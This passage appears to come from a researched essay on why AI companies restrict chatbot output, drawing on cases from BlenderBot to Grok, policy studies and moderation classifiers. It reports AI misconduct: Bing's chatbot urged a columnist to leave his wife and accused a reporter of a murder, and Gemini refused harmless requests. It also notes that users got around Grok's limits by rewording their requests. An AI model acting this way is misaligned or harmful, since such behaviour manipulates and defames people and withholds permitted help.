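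### Meta's two demonstrations

Meta released a public demo of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on Friday, 5 August 2022. Over the weekend, the chatbot repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. One screenshot on Twitter appeared to show it describing Jews as "overrepresented among America's super rich," according to Fortune (2022). It also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "great and a very smart man" in one conversation and "too creepy and manipulative" in another, as Meyer reported in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (2022).

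Meta left the chatbot online. On Monday Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, wrote that the offensive replies were painful to see but that researchers needed public demonstrations to build better systems. According to her note, in Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users had given feedback on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages. They had flagged 0.11% as inappropriate, or fewer than 300 messages, which was enough to cause a weekend of bad headlines.

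Meta had expected trouble and restricted the chatbot before the launch. Users had to be adults in the United States and promise not to deliberately provoke offensive statements. Meyer suspected that keeping the demonstration out of countries such as Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime, also saved Meta legal trouble. When BlenderBot detected a sensitive topic, it tried to change the subject. Meta acknowledged that this could make the chatbot less engaging. In January 2023, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the public had found BlenderBot boring "because it was made safe." Meta later trained a new version on conversations from the demonstration, and ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* describes the new version's replies as safer in difficult conversations.

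Galactica, a model Meta had trained on 48 million scientific papers, fared worse. Meta promoted it as a tool that could summarize research and write encyclopaedia articles, but it produced false science that sounded convincing, some of it offensive. Meta withdrew the demonstration on 17 November 2022, after three days. Pineau later told VentureBeat that the company had wanted to avoid misleading people and had probably misjudged their expectations.

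When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun answered that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face." This is unusually good evidence, because LeCun blamed bad publicity for the restriction when a safety reason would have sounded better. But the form limited who could use the model, not what it could write. Someone leaked the files about a week later, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

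ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica and also invented facts, as OpenAI had warned users it might. It still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The two were received differently partly because Meta had promoted Galactica for science, where errors matter more. The companies' reputations probably also played a part. A Google employee quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that people saw OpenAI as newer, with "fewer sins to pay for," and that it could get away with more for now.

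### Why Google held LaMDA back

Google had more to lose than OpenAI and waited longer. Google engineer Daniel De Freitas had started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and the company described it in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release it, at least to a limited group. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, a former product manager says in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

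The team, now including the prominent researcher Noam Shazeer, renamed the chatbot LaMDA. In May 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper airplane. A year later, Google considered releasing a version but decided against it after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, caused controversy inside the company by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. In August 2022, Google let some users try it in an app, but only in structured scenarios.

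About a week after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* reports that Pichai and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, replied that a chatbot's mistakes could damage people's trust in Google's other products. They said the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk," according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. These remarks to staff are better evidence than a press release, but the executives also had to explain why a much smaller company was ahead, and protecting Google's reputation was a more flattering explanation than being slow.

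Google had other reasons to wait. A chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for search advertisements than a page of links, and Google might be liable if that answer was harmful or plagiarized. Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Since that business depends on people trusting the search engine, Google's fear for its reputation is hard to separate from its fear of losing income.

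Reputation is also hard to separate from principle. Google adopted its AI principles in 2018, after the staff protest over the drone contract and a public backlash against Duplex, a system that could phone restaurants without revealing it was a machine. The principles that leaders cited against Meena in 2020 were therefore partly a response to earlier bad publicity.

Google also lost staff because of its caution. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia later sued. Others left to start Cohere, Adept and Inflection. So a company that restricts its models to protect its image among recruits may lose some of the researchers it most wants to keep.

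Google announced Bard in February 2023. As it sped up its releases, Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told the ethics reviewers that they might have to accept lower scores on some safety measures. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that a product might need to score only 80 or 85% on "fairness" (reducing bias) instead of 99%, while engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety. Google therefore kept its child safety standard, which was backed by criminal law, while relaxing the fairness standard, which mostly protected it from embarrassment over bias.

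### Sydney and the five-turn limit

Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but on 7 February 2023 it took the risk again and launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, for people on a waiting list. The chatbot used OpenAI's technology, and an early version had been called Sydney. A week later the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours. The chatbot wrote "I'm in love with you" and urged him to leave his wife, according to Mollman's *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (2023). It also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*.

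Microsoft blamed Bing's behavior on conversations of 15 or more questions, although the Associated Press found that Bing could become defensive after a handful. On 17 February, the day after Roose's article appeared, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long chats could confuse the model. That was probably true, but the timing suggests that Microsoft acted when it did because of the publicity. A company can impose a limit like this almost immediately, while retraining a model takes much longer. Microsoft could also do it with little disruption, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

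Users complained about the limits too. Within days Microsoft raised them to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reports that by March the limits were 10 and 120, and Bing had reached 100 million daily users. The headline of Bicheno (2023), *Microsoft hits the publicity jackpot with unhinged Bing*, had already suggested that the scandal was good for the company, and it may have been, since few people had been talking about Bing.

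ChatGPT used similar technology but usually declined or dodged provocative questions, so the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had decided to remove those guardrails. The Tay scandal had not made Microsoft cautious enough to prevent a second one. Fear of bad publicity evidently matters less to a company that sees a chance to take customers from a much larger rival.

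### What the written policies reveal

Klyman's study is a broader test than these cases, though it describes policies as of April 2024. Klyman read the 30 developers' policies line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses, and recorded in a table which policies explicitly named each one.

Twenty-six policies named misinformation or disinformation, while 21 named child sexual abuse material or other harm to children. Klyman thinks this suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. More than 40 of the 127 categories concern content that may be illegal, such as fraud, defamation and malware, so Klyman concludes that developers also want to reduce their liability.

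The first inference is weak because all 30 policies also contain a general ban on unlawful content. Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, so the nine policies that don't name it still forbid it. But most false statements are legal, so a developer who wants to ban them has to name them. Policies written without any concern for publicity could therefore have produced the same counts.

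The general ban also weakens the inference about liability. A company whose contract already forbids everything unlawful gains little protection by naming fraud separately, though a specific ban may be easier to enforce and may discourage some users. Some of the 40 categories are ambiguous. Hate speech, for example, brings very bad publicity everywhere, but much of it is legal in the United States.

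Bans on content that is legal are more informative. Nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney, prohibited political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. If fear of bad publicity had determined these policies, the most famous companies should have been the strictest.

But an acceptable use policy is a poor defence against screenshots, because it binds only the user. A company worried about screenshots would put its effort into training and filters. A policy can still make a company look responsible, and Klyman suggests that some firms publish one for that purpose. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Developers of open-weight models, who often can't enforce their rules against individual users, prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for other developers. Klyman also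 offers a less cynical explanation for the difference, that many open-weight developers copy a standard licence with a long list of restrictions.

### When caution is the embarrassment

A restriction can itself cause bad publicity. On 22 February 2024, Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from generating images of people, a feature it had introduced three weeks earlier. Users had complained about "woke" and historically inaccurate pictures, as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). For example, requests for German soldiers of the Second World War had produced people of colour in uniform.

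Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators and to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Both faults came from precautions Google had taken against bad publicity, and they drew bad publicity of a different kind.

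Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 4.4% the following Monday. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* quoted an analyst, Ben Reitzes, who warned that such problems could make Google look like "an unreliable source for AI." Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* put the company's loss in market value since the pause at $96.9 billion. That is close to the loss after Bard's advertisement, although Google had been too careless with Bard and had tuned Gemini too carefully. Investors seem to have worried in both cases about whether Google could build a good AI product, so their reaction does not show that they wanted more restrictions or fewer.

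Google responded to the complaints about Gemini by blocking all pictures of people, and it didn't begin to bring them back for about six months. In an emergency, a company usually blocks too much because that is the fastest way to stop new screenshots.

Over a longer period, bad publicity can also push a company to loosen its rules. In early 2023, conservatives were alarmed that ChatGPT would write a poem admiring Joe Biden but not one admiring Donald Trump. OpenAI promised to let users customize the chatbot, even if this meant output that "other people (ourselves included) may strongly disagree with," as Prakash reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023). OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse to praise any politician, but it chose the more permissive solution, at least in principle.

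Fear of bad publicity therefore pushes firms to avoid whatever their critics are complaining about, which may be a slur one year and a refusal the next. It affects famous companies more than obscure ones, and it most influences output that looks bad in a single screenshot, such as racism, sex or political favouritism. It gives firms much less reason to prevent harm that develops over months of private conversation, because the user may never show those messages to anyone. OpenAI's early rules on hate, adult content and politics fit this pattern well, but its rules on spam and malware don't. The "G-rated" policy for DALL·E 2 fits best, since a shocking picture needs no explanation and people can share it without the prompt that produced it.

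## What did AI firms take over from social media?

Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may explain why OpenAI wanted content rules, but not where it got its list. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had been writing such lists for more than a decade. Eight of the nine categories OpenAI published in November 2021, all except political content, have a counterpart among the headings of Meta's Community Standards, the rules for Facebook users.

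### How platforms came to govern speech

For *The New Governors* (2018), law professor Kate Klonick interviewed people who had built the big platforms' moderation systems. Section 230 left platforms free to carry almost anything, yet they took down a lot of legal speech. Klonick attributes this partly to a sense of corporate responsibility but mainly to money, since platforms sell advertising and users leave sites they find unpleasant. Facebook's first moderators worked from a one-page list of things to delete, and also deleted anything else that made them feel bad. As the staff grew and contractors abroad took over much of the work, Facebook expanded the list into a long, detailed code so that moderators in different countries would apply it in the same way.

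In *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie argues that moderation is the core of what a platform offers, because few people would use one that let everything through. He also noticed how similar the big platforms' guidelines were. The companies had the same kinds of trouble, looked to each other for solutions, and drew on a much longer history of regulating speech. OpenAI could therefore have arrived at a list like Facebook's without copying it, so similar wording would be stronger evidence of copying than similar headings.

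### The rules side by side

| Category | OpenAI, November 2021 | Facebook, at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | Promoting hate based on identity | Attacking people over a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or serious disease |
| Harassment | Harassing, threatening or bullying an individual | Bullying and harassment, with less protection for public figures |
| Violence | Promoting or glorifying violence | Glorifying violence, threatening it or inciting it |
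| Self-harm | Promoting or depicting suicide, cutting or eating disorders | Promoting suicide, self-injury or eating disorders |
| Sexual content | Anything meant to arouse, except sex education and wellness | Sexual activity and most nudity, with exceptions such as protest and art |
| Politics | Attempts to influence the political process | No general ban |

The best evidence of copying is in the rules on violence. OpenAI prohibited content that "celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others," and Facebook's rule on graphic violence, as published in 2018, had contained the same seven words. The two companies are unlikely to have chosen identical wording independently, even if each decided on its own to ban such content.

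Other AI firms' rules show similar traces of social media policy. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) reproduces the hate speech rule of Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. The rule protects people on grounds including race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, disease and age. Twitter's list began with the same three items and also included age and serious disease. Microsoft's rules for Bing's image generator forbid content that "praises, supports, promotes, glorifies, encourages" self-injury, which reads like a rule for people posting about their own lives.

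OpenAI copied the category headings of social media content rules but few of the exceptions. In October 2021, Twitter locked the account of Robert Grimm, a computer scientist who had tweeted about looking forward to oil executives facing capital punishment for genocide. Grimm (2026) recounts in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* that Twitter's rule against wishing harm on people included examples and allowed for context. The rule exempted users from a penalty for some wishes made in outrage, such as those against rapists. In November 2021, OpenAI published its own list, with about one line for each category.

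Twitter allowed pornography if users labelled it, while Facebook removed sexual images by default. OpenAI followed Facebook's approach and was stricter about images. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), a comparison of image generators, found that OpenAI and Midjourney treated all nudity as unsafe, even when it wasn't explicit.

In the same comparison, only OpenAI listed politics as unsafe. Facebook had rules against fake accounts and misinformation, but its users could campaign as much as they liked. OpenAI based its political rule on the forecasts of misuse it described in its March 2022 review. Its present rule, according to OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, covers "scaled campaign messaging," which is a natural worry for a company whose product can write text in bulk.

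### Who brought the rules across

Dave Willner is the clearest personal link between social media and AI firms. According to *Dave Willner*, a short biography from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, he started at Facebook in 2008, then joined its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies. He left in 2013 and later built the team that wrote Airbnb's community policies. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he became a consultant to OpenAI and then its first head of trust and safety, the industry's term for the staff and systems that write and enforce content rules.

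NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* dates Willner's appointment to February 2022. He was therefore in charge when OpenAI wrote the rules for DALL·E 2 and the guidelines for ChatGPT's raters, but the nine categories came three months earlier. He may already have been consulting by then, though the biography gives no start date for that work. Facebook published the seven words about suffering and humiliation five years after he left, so someone at OpenAI probably took them from Facebook's public rules.

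### Software trained partly on tweets

OpenAI's free content filter, the Moderation endpoint, uses a program called a classifier to sort text into categories. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the classifier and cites YouTube's and Reddit's moderation systems as existing examples. The paper's five main categories are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with none for politics. Facebook also restricted all five.

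The definitions behind OpenAI's software grade some categories by severity. Hateful text that threatens or calls for violence ranks above derogatory stereotypes, and quoting a hateful remark to comment on it is acceptable. In 2018, Facebook likewise sorted attacks on protected groups into three tiers, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), and let people quote hate speech to criticize it. Some exceptions missing from OpenAI's public list therefore remained in these definitions.

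The main technical problem was that harmful text is rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm. For categories with hardly any examples, the company used GPT-3 to generate some. It trained a first classifier, ran it over a large random sample of customers' text, and selected passages for people to label. It picked some at random, some that the classifier rated as likely violations, and some for which the classifier's output was most uncertain. OpenAI then retrained the classifier on the labeled passages and repeated the process. In a test, about 40% of the passages chosen this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones.

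Markov and colleagues compared OpenAI's classifier with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit for finding toxic online comments. They used a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when a program catches most of the bad text and flags little else. On public text labelled according to OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.80 for hate and 0.74 for violence, against 0.69 and 0.52 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's own collection of comments, Perspective did better, scoring 0.75 for threats against 0.61 for OpenAI's classifier. Each program did best on the definitions its makers had used, so these results don't show that either was better in general.

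In another experiment, Markov and colleagues trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples, drawn from academic collections and the web, and found that it performed poorly on text from OpenAI's service. It scored 0.42 for hate and only 0.06 for self-harm. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled ones from the service, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.62. Customers' text was usually much longer than the public examples, many of which came from Wikipedia and Twitter. At one stage the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples it had learned from were tweets.

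An early version of OpenAI's filter also classified "black women" as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI reduced such errors by adding harmless examples to the training data, but couldn't eliminate them. A filter with this fault blocks innocent requests about the people a hate speech rule is meant to protect.

### The labelling work in Kenya

OpenAI also used a contractor that moderated content for Facebook. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with workers in Nairobi. About three dozen people, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, labelled the passages. OpenAI confirmed that the work contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo writes that the method came from the "playbook" of companies like Facebook,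 which had already trained software to recognize hate speech from labelled examples.

OpenAI's three contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000 in total and set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Three of them told Perrigo that they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's labellers had access to mental health support and could opt out at any time. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful.

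Sama cancelled its labelling work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. It blamed a separate project, saying OpenAI had asked for some categories of illegal images. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. Sama's managers told workers that the company cancelled because *TIME* had just published an investigation of its moderation work for Facebook.

### Pressure, imitation or professional habit?

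In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field grow so alike, even when this doesn't make them more efficient. Governments or others they depend on put pressure on them. When they are unsure what to do, they imitate organizations that seem successful. And they hire people with the same training and careers, who bring shared ideas of how to do the job. DiMaggio and Powell warned that the three are often hard to separate in practice.

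Government pressure explains little of OpenAI's list directly, since no government had asked for it, but it may have had an indirect effect. Facebook wrote in its *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2022* (2022), which a German law on illegal online content required, that its worldwide standards often track, "to some degree," what is unlawful in Germany. An American AI firm that copied Facebook's hate speech rule therefore adopted something close to European law, although most hate speech is legal in the United States.

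Imitation under uncertainty best explains OpenAI's 2021 list of content categories. OpenAI was about to end its waiting list and needed rules it could apply to thousands of strangers. Markov and colleagues complained that there was no widely agreed way to categorize undesired content, and OpenAI admitted in its March 2022 review that it had been slower to deal with misuse where it had no clear policy. Borrowing Facebook's categories was a quick solution, and the shared wording suggests that OpenAI did so.

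Professional habit better explains the restrictions from 2022 on, when OpenAI had a trust and safety department run by Dave Willner, who had done the same job elsewhere. Trust and safety was by then a recognized profession, with its own association, founded in 2020. But Willner's career is only one case, and it doesn't show how many of the people writing rules at other AI firms came from social media.

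AI firms then copied each other. When Meta, a social media company, released its Llama 2 model in 2023, it put an acceptable use policy in the licence. Klyman notes that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, used that licence. Meta's rules therefore applied directly to other developers' models.

### Where the precedent fits badly

Facebook's reasons for its rules mostly concern the other people on the site. Meta's policy, before the company loosened it in 2025, said that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion." When someone privately asks a chatbot for a bigoted joke, nobody else is there to feel intimidated. If he then posts the joke on a website, its moderators can remove it. Digital Trends reports that Facebook removes sexual images by default to keep out pictures of children and of people who haven't consented. A written love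 scene between fictional adults involves neither. Facebook's reasons therefore don't automatically apply to chatbots, though AI firms may have other good reasons to restrict such content.

The precedent of social media suits an AI product that is also a social network. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes measures against misuse in comments, profiles and messages as well as in the videos.

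A social media platform usually acts after a user has published something, often because another user has complained. A chatbot company has to decide in advance what its product will write, and no bystander sees a private conversation and can report a bad answer. Klyman points out that acceptable use policies for AI models restrict what the models produce, while those for older technologies restrict what users put in. Klyman's closest comparison is with public libraries that lend people a 3D printer but forbid them to print untraceable guns, sex toys or swastikas.

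Deciding in advance also means deciding with little context. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their system would label "I will kill you" as violent, though the sentence might be unobjectionable in fiction. A filter checking one paragraph of a draft may not have enough text to recognize it as part of a story, as a moderator looking at the published version can.

Platforms also have options between leaving a post up and deleting it. Meta's *Community Standards* provide for warning screens and adults-only content. Users can appeal, although the process may be dismal. Twitter's form limited Grimm's appeal to about the length of a tweet, and the rejection email was a template that nobody had filled in. Grimm tried again with another form, waited three weeks without an answer, and deleted the tweet. A chatbot's refusal usually comes with no appeal, but the user, unlike a suspended Twitter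 user, can rephrase the request and try again at once.

OpenAI took over the social media platforms' harshest penalty, closing a user's account. In May 2022 it reported that it deactivated accounts after human reviewers confirmed that an image violated the DALL·E 2 policy. It also checked images that users had only downloaded, so people could lose their accounts over pictures they had shown to no one.

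The Future of Free Speech reports that Facebook once asked users who posted satire about hate speech to attach their names to it, because people behave more responsibly when others can hold them to account. A chatbot has no author to name except its maker. Even refusing a request can cause offence. OpenAI's image generator used to decline requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian." According to The Decoder, the company later recognized that these refusals implied there was something wrong with looking Asian.

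AI firms therefore had to write rules that social media platforms had never needed, for how their own product should speak. Facebook never had to choose a tone for its users or decide how they should discuss abortion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets such rules for its models, and one of its stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. Companies rarely admit this motive in the rulebook itself, and the admission supports the view that the borrowed categories served OpenAI's interests as well as its users'.

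Facebook's list doesn't include some dangers of chatbots, such as the emotional attachment that an early answer on OpenAI's developer forum had warned about. Platforms apply their rules to one post at a time, but an attachment forms over hundreds of messages that may each be harmless. None of OpenAI's nine categories of forbidden content covered it.

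## What did app stores, payment companies and model suppliers demand?

Social media companies sometimes set their rules under outside pressure. On 16 November 2018, the blogging site Tumblr, which had long allowed pornography, disappeared from Apple's App Store. A few days later, Tumblr explained that a check had found child sexual abuse images its filter had missed. On 3 December, it announced a ban on nearly all adult content, legal or not. The app was back in the store by the time the ban took effect two weeks later.

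Apple probably sped up a ban that Tumblr had mostly decided on already. A former Tumblr engineer told Vox that the ban had been in preparation for about six months, partly because Tumblr's owner, Verizon, had trouble selling advertisements next to pornography. Visits fell by nearly a third within a few months of the ban, and in 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr for a reported $3 million or less, though Yahoo had paid $1.1 billion for it in 2013.

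### How a private company can regulate

A private gatekeeper is a company, such as an app store or card network, that can cut a firm off from its customers by refusing it service. In most countries, people can install iPhone apps only from Apple's store. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app, and developers are responsible for everything in it, including third-party software. Developers who object can use other app marketplaces in the European Union and Japan. Elsewhere, they can offer their product on a website.

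A gatekeeper like Apple can keep pornography out of its App Store, even though the First Amendment stops American legislatures from banning most pornography made for adults. People who sue over a chatbot's words have to prove harm and usually fault, but Apple can reject an app just by deciding that it breaks the store's rules. A developer who disagrees can appeal to a board within Apple.

In 1986 the law professor Reinier Kraakman explained that lawmakers like to work through gatekeepers, such as banks and accountants, because making them withhold their help is often easier than catching every wrongdoer. He added that this fails if wrongdoers can find a more accommodating gatekeeper. In most countries iPhone developers have no alternative to Apple's App Store, but a company that rents a language model may be able to switch suppliers, as OpenAI found out in 2021.

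### AI Dungeon and its only supplier

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched it in December 2019 with OpenAI's technology. In summer 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 and used the game in its own marketing (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models, so it could shut the game down.

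In early 2021, Latitude and OpenAI learned that some players were using AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on who raised the problem. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that a new monitoring system revealed the stories and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it noticed players publishing such stories and started the discussion with OpenAI itself. According to Techdirt, Altman said that some moderation decisions were hard but this one was not.

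OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit these stories. Latitude agreed with the new rule, but the two companies disagreed about how to enforce it. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence, or build its own in very little time. It chose to build its own, and later wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

The rushed filter blocked many harmless stories. Software also banned players automatically, some of them by mistake. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude's staff had to read players' stories, including private ones, and many players were angrier about this than about the filter.

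Some of the banned players had not written the offending text. Latitude had trained the model further on a collection of stories to suit it to the game, and players found unsafe material in that collection. Latitude removed it and trained a new model. It later concluded that OpenAI's original model "also contained unsafe data." If so, OpenAI was threatening to cut off Latitude partly over text that resulted from OpenAI's own training data.

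In August 2021 the companies reached a compromise. When a request triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would answer it instead, more slowly but under Latitude's looser rules. Latitude also stopped reading players' private stories. Sexual stories about children remained forbidden, but players could again write about sex and violence as long as OpenAI's model didn't generate the text. OpenAI evidently cared more about what its own model produced than about what people could read in the game. Fear for its reputation explains this more easily than a belief that such stories were harmful.

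By the end of 2021, Latitude had moved the game to Jurassic-1, from OpenAI's competitor AI21 Labs, and GPT-J, an open-weight model. OpenAI's pressure had worked within weeks, but it had also driven away a well-known customer. Latitude says it no longer depends on any one supplier. Some players had already left for NovelAI, a rival service that members of the game's community launched in June 2021, also using open-weight models. NovelAI encrypted players' stories and promised not to filter them.

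OpenAI based many of its early restrictions on forecasts of misuse, but it adopted this one after an incident. Its list of nine forbidden categories, which included a ban on nearly all adult content, followed about six months later. AI Dungeon may have contributed to that ban, though OpenAI gave only a technical reason for it.

### What Apple and Google ask of AI apps

Most of the rules Apple applies to chatbots predate them. Apple excludes content that is "in exceptionally poor taste, or just plain creepy," along with mean-spirited remarks about religion, race or gender, realistic depictions of torture, and "overtly sexual or pornographic material." It also requires apps that carry content from users to have a filter, a way to report offensive material and a way to block abusive users.

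Apple deliberately leaves the limits vague. It says it will reject anything "over the line" and describes that line by quoting a Supreme Court justice on obscenity, "I'll know it when I see it." It also warns that a new kind of app can lead to new rules at any time. A careful developer will therefore stay well inside the written rules, because a rejection can delay a product for weeks and nobody can predict what will cause one.

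Google was the first of the two to write a separate policy for AI. It announced the policy for its Play store on 25 October 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report* (2023). Google's *AI-Generated Content* tells developers to follow the store's existing rules, which includes "prohibiting and preventing the generation of Restricted Content," such as content that exploits children or helps people deceive others. Users must be able to report offensive output without leaving the app. Google (2024) reminded developers that it could reject or remove apps that did not comply.

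Google holds developers responsible for ensuring that their apps do not generate offensive content. This is demanding for small developers, because most of them rent a model from a company such as OpenAI and can't know everything it will write. The easiest solution is to rent a model that already refuses requests for offensive content, or one that comes with a free filter. Store rules may therefore have made restricted models more attractive to business customers, even when the model's maker had no app of its own.

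### BlueMail's update

In early 2023, Apple refused an update to the email app BlueMail because a new feature might show children inappropriate content. The feature used OpenAI's technology to write messages from the user's earlier emails and calendar. Apple asked the developer, Blix, either to filter the content or to raise the app's age rating from four to 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple Seemingly Restricting Generative AI Apps to 17+ or Older*, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

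Blix said that the app already had a filter and that the higher rating would put off new users. It also complained that other apps advertising similar features had no such rating. According to *Apple just blocked the update of a ChatGPT-powered app* (Morris, 2023), Google had accepted the Android version without asking for a change of age rating. Microsoft's Bing app, which now included its chatbot, was rated 17+ in Apple's store but not in Google's. Blix appealed, and Apple approved the update soon afterwards, once Blix assured it that the feature was moderated.

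An email program is an unlikely source of obscene material, so Apple seems to have been reacting to the technology more than to anything BlueMail had produced. Two weeks earlier, Bing's chatbot had told a reporter to leave his wife. Apple made restriction commercially useful by accepting a filter in place of an adult rating, because a developer with a good filter could avoid losing its younger users.

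### Grok in January 2026

Apple had a much harder case in January 2026, when users of X, formerly Twitter, were asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Both products belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. Grok produced sexualized pictures of real women and children without their consent, and users shared them on X. That spring, Sen. Ossoff wrote to Apple, citing a *New York Times* report that Grok had produced millions of sexualized images within days (Sen. Ossoff's office, *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026).

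Late on 8 January, X limited the image feature to paying subscribers. The next day three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from their stores until X dealt with the violations. Wyden, a co-author of Section 230, said X's change only made users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images," Smalley reported in *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X over sexualized deepfakes*. Neither company answered Smalley's request for comment.

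Apple has long defended its control over iPhone apps, in court and in public, by saying that its review keeps users safe. Leaving Grok alone would "undermine your claims in public and in court," the senators wrote, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Sen. Wyden's office. If a judge concluded that the review didn't protect users, Apple would find it harder to justify a system that earns it a commission on many purchases.

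Apple didn't remove X or Grok, but it had begun to pressure xAI privately. Its reply to the senators, dated 30 January, became public only when NBC News obtained it in April. Apple contacted the teams behind both apps "after it received complaints and saw news coverage of the scandal," according to NBC's report, which 9to5Mac quotes. Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation.

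Apple rejected the first updated version of Grok, saying the "changes didn't go far enough." xAI then submitted new versions of X and Grok. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations," but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app, according to the passage of the letter that MacTech (2026) reproduced. After more discussions and changes, Apple accepted a later version of Grok.

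It is harder to say how much Apple's threat achieved, because governments were acting during the same weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* therefore goes too far in calling Apple "the instigator of the changes." The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* links Apple's demands to several restrictions that xAI announced that month, including limits on editing pictures of real people and a block on generating some images in certain countries. The country-specific block looks like a response to local laws, since Apple's guidelines are much the same everywhere. The limits on editing pictures of real people fit Apple's demands better.

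The restrictions were also incomplete. NBC News found in April that far fewer sexualized fakes were appearing on X, but that Grok would still make them for some users who reworded their requests. Apple's reviewers check a version of the app before its release, but they can't check every picture Grok later generates on xAI's computers.

### Why the stores act unevenly

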